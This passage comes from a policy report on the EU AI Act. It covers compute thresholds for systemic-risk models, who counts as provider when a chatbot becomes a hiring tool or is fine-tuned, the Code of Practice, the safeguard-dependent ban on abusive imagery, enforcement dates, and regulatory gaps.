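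A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because it classifies the model, not the system around it. It will consider evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a new model could avoid the heavier duties even if it is as dangerous as one that qualified two years earlier. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds.

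The guidelines also settle some disputes about which computing counts. Developers must include the computing they used to generate private training data, even data they discarded. They can leave out failed research experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distilled into the new one. A small model can therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and stay below the threshold.

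| Product | What the Act requires before release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | The developer |
| Model with systemic risk | The same, plus notification, evaluation and risk reduction | The developer, though the Commission can test the model |
| Hiring tool, from December 2027 | Conformity assessment | The company that provides the tool |
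| Biometric identification system, from December 2027 | Conformity assessment | An outside body in some cases |

### One chatbot, three companies

Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, uses hypothetical cases to work out who is responsible when a product changes hands. Two of these cases can be combined to follow a single chatbot through the Act, assuming the high-risk rules already apply.

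The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts a product on the market under its own name. A developer that trains a language model and releases it as a chatbot is the provider of both the model and the system.

A recruitment firm then pays for access to the chatbot and builds a hiring tool on it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The firm hasn't altered the model, but it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, this makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, so it must carry out the conformity assessment. The developer remains responsible for the model.

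Finally, a retailer that uses the tool to fill shop jobs fine-tunes it on performance reviews and attendance records, so that it can also select employees for promotion. If the original provider didn't plan for this change in its assessment, the change is probably a "substantial modification", which makes the retailer the provider of the modified tool and requires a new assessment.

| Step | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
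|---|---|---|
| Release of the chatbot | Developer | Developer |
| Hiring tool built on the chatbot | Developer | Recruitment firm |
| Ordinary fine-tuning for promotions | Developer | Retailer |
| Fine-tuning with over a third of the original computing | Retailer | Retailer |

The recruitment firm can't assess its tool properly without knowing how the model behaves. The 2026 amendments therefore specify what the original provider of a system must give the new provider, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule, which has no such exception, requires suppliers to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a developer that has opted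 out of the first duty must still meet the second.

### When does fine-tuning create a new provider?

The last row of the table comes from the European Commission's guidelines, because the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25.

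If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, this means a company modifying a very large model can use far more compute if it knows the original figure. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the company can use up to 10^26 before it becomes a provider, about thirty times the fixed threshold.

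A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties and must notify the Commission.

The threshold depends on how much training a modifier adds, regardless of what the training teaches, so it doesn't catch brief fine-tuning that restores or adds a dangerous capability. Glarou and Jaggi's removal method, for example, stopped working after further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. For a model of a given size, computing rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so this training was more than 3,000 times too small to reach the threshold. Larger models may need more, but the gap is very large.

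The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the small number as a benefit, because most people who adapt a model avoid a provider's obligations. That is sensible for a business that trains a model on its product catalogue. The threshold also suits duties such as summarising new training data, since a modifier that uses little data has little to summarise, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

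Two other parts of the rules reduce the problem. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's capabilities. The guidelines also justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer can't foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee the effects of smaller changes and include them in its risk assessment, much as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its open-weight model to find the worst case. Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have this duty.

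### Can a developer exclude high-risk uses?

A general chatbot can rank job applicants whether or not its developer approves. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that forbidding this use in the terms of service may not be enough for the developer to avoid the high-risk rules.

Under the draft, published in May, a system presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded the high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms would not help a provider whose advertising or examples promoted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this "may set a high bar", because many developers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies. But Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU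 AI Act* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse isn't in itself part of the intended purpose. A developer that keeps recruitment out of all its materials therefore wouldn't become the provider of a hiring tool just because some customers ignored its terms.

The draft makes it harder for developers to sell a product for every purpose while disclaiming responsibility for the sensitive ones. But most developers will probably exclude the listed uses, because otherwise they would have to assess their chatbots for hiring, marking exams and everything else on the list. A clear exclusion also frees the developer from its duty to help the recruitment firm, which would then have to assess a tool built on a model it knows little about.

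The guidelines were still a draft at the end of July, and even a final version wouldn't bind the courts.

### The Code of Practice

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four specific risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides what level of each risk is acceptable and whether the model meets that level.

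Under the code, developers assess particular dangers as part of assessing the whole model. The assessment of weapons and cyberattack risks depends largely on what the model can do, while the assessment of loss of control also depends on how the model tends to behave. If any one risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it or hold back the model.

Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must explain how else they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make the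 code binding on everyone.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The 2026 amendments also added something close to a capability-specific rule. From 2 December 2026, they ban certain systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to any system intended to generate such material. It also applies to a general system if its capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

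The European Union explains in the preamble that providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images, but they have to keep people from using it for the banned purpose. The EU suggests filtering the training data, training the model to refuse such requests, filtering outputs and monitoring for abuse. An image generator can therefore stay on the market with one kind of output blocked.

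The rule does not specify a required detection rate. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Regulators and companies will therefore have to argue about what is sufficient. They may also disagree about whether fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the original developer may not be responsible for the result.

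### Dates and enforcement

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
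| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For now, the recruitment firm doesn't need a conformity assessment. If its tool is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

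The Commission enforces the rules for models through its AI Office. Since August it has been able to demand information, test models, require developers to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected those discussions to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The US government had no comparable law in June and used export controls instead.

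The AI Office generally also supervises systems built by the same company as the model. Here a separate firm made the hiring tool, so a national authority will oversee the tool while the AI Office oversees the model. If the model ranks women unfairly, both regulators may have to investigate. The recruitment firm can also complain to the AI Office about the developer.

### Duplicated duties

Companies that make regulated products complain that they must satisfy both the AI Act and older safety laws. The European Union partly accepted this complaint in the 2026 amendments, acknowledging that the Act might overlap with the rules for machinery and moving AI in machines to the machinery law. The Commission can also waive particular requirements for other products, such as medical devices, if existing law protects people equally well. Cars and aircraft were already mostly outside the Act's direct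 requirements, so a system like Tesla's falls mainly under vehicle law.

Some duplication remains. Schnurr notes that the AI Act and the machinery law define "safety component" differently, so a company may have to apply two definitions to the same part. He also worries that a broad reading of Article 25 would classify many ordinary users of AI as providers. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, although the paper states that its views are the author's own.

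### Gaps between the layers

Schnurr also identifies gaps, which matter more for general-purpose AI. The test for a substantial modification compares a system with its original assessment, but nobody has assessed a general chatbot for a particular purpose. Suppose a company gives all its employees a chatbot, and its recruiters start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. No one has decided to build a hiring tool, and it is unclear when the company becomes the provider of one.

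Agents make it harder to assign responsibility. An agent with access to a company's files might start sorting job applications as one step in a larger task, even though neither its developer nor the company intended it for recruitment. Article 25 assumes that someone has changed the system's purpose. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify who is responsible when the purpose results from the agent's own actions.

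Small changes can also add up. A firm might retrain its hiring tool every year, lower the score needed for the shortlist and switch to a newer model, without any single change being substantial. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges this would raise companies' costs.

In another of his examples, a hospital uses four AI systems, each from a different company and assessed separately. The first estimates how risky an operation is for a patient, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert staff if the patient gets worse after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes the meaning of its scores. The third system may then give worse warnings, even though it hasn't been changed. The update was part of a plan approved in advance,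 so it probably doesn't require a new assessment of either system.

The Act also leaves a gap for criminal misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack isn't using it for a purpose its provider intended, so the high-risk rules don't apply. The duties for models with systemic risk cover such misuse, but only for models above the threshold or designated by the Commission. For a smaller open-source model, the developer's only duties under the model rules are the copyright policy and the training data summary, even if a few hours of fine-tuning would make the model dangerous.
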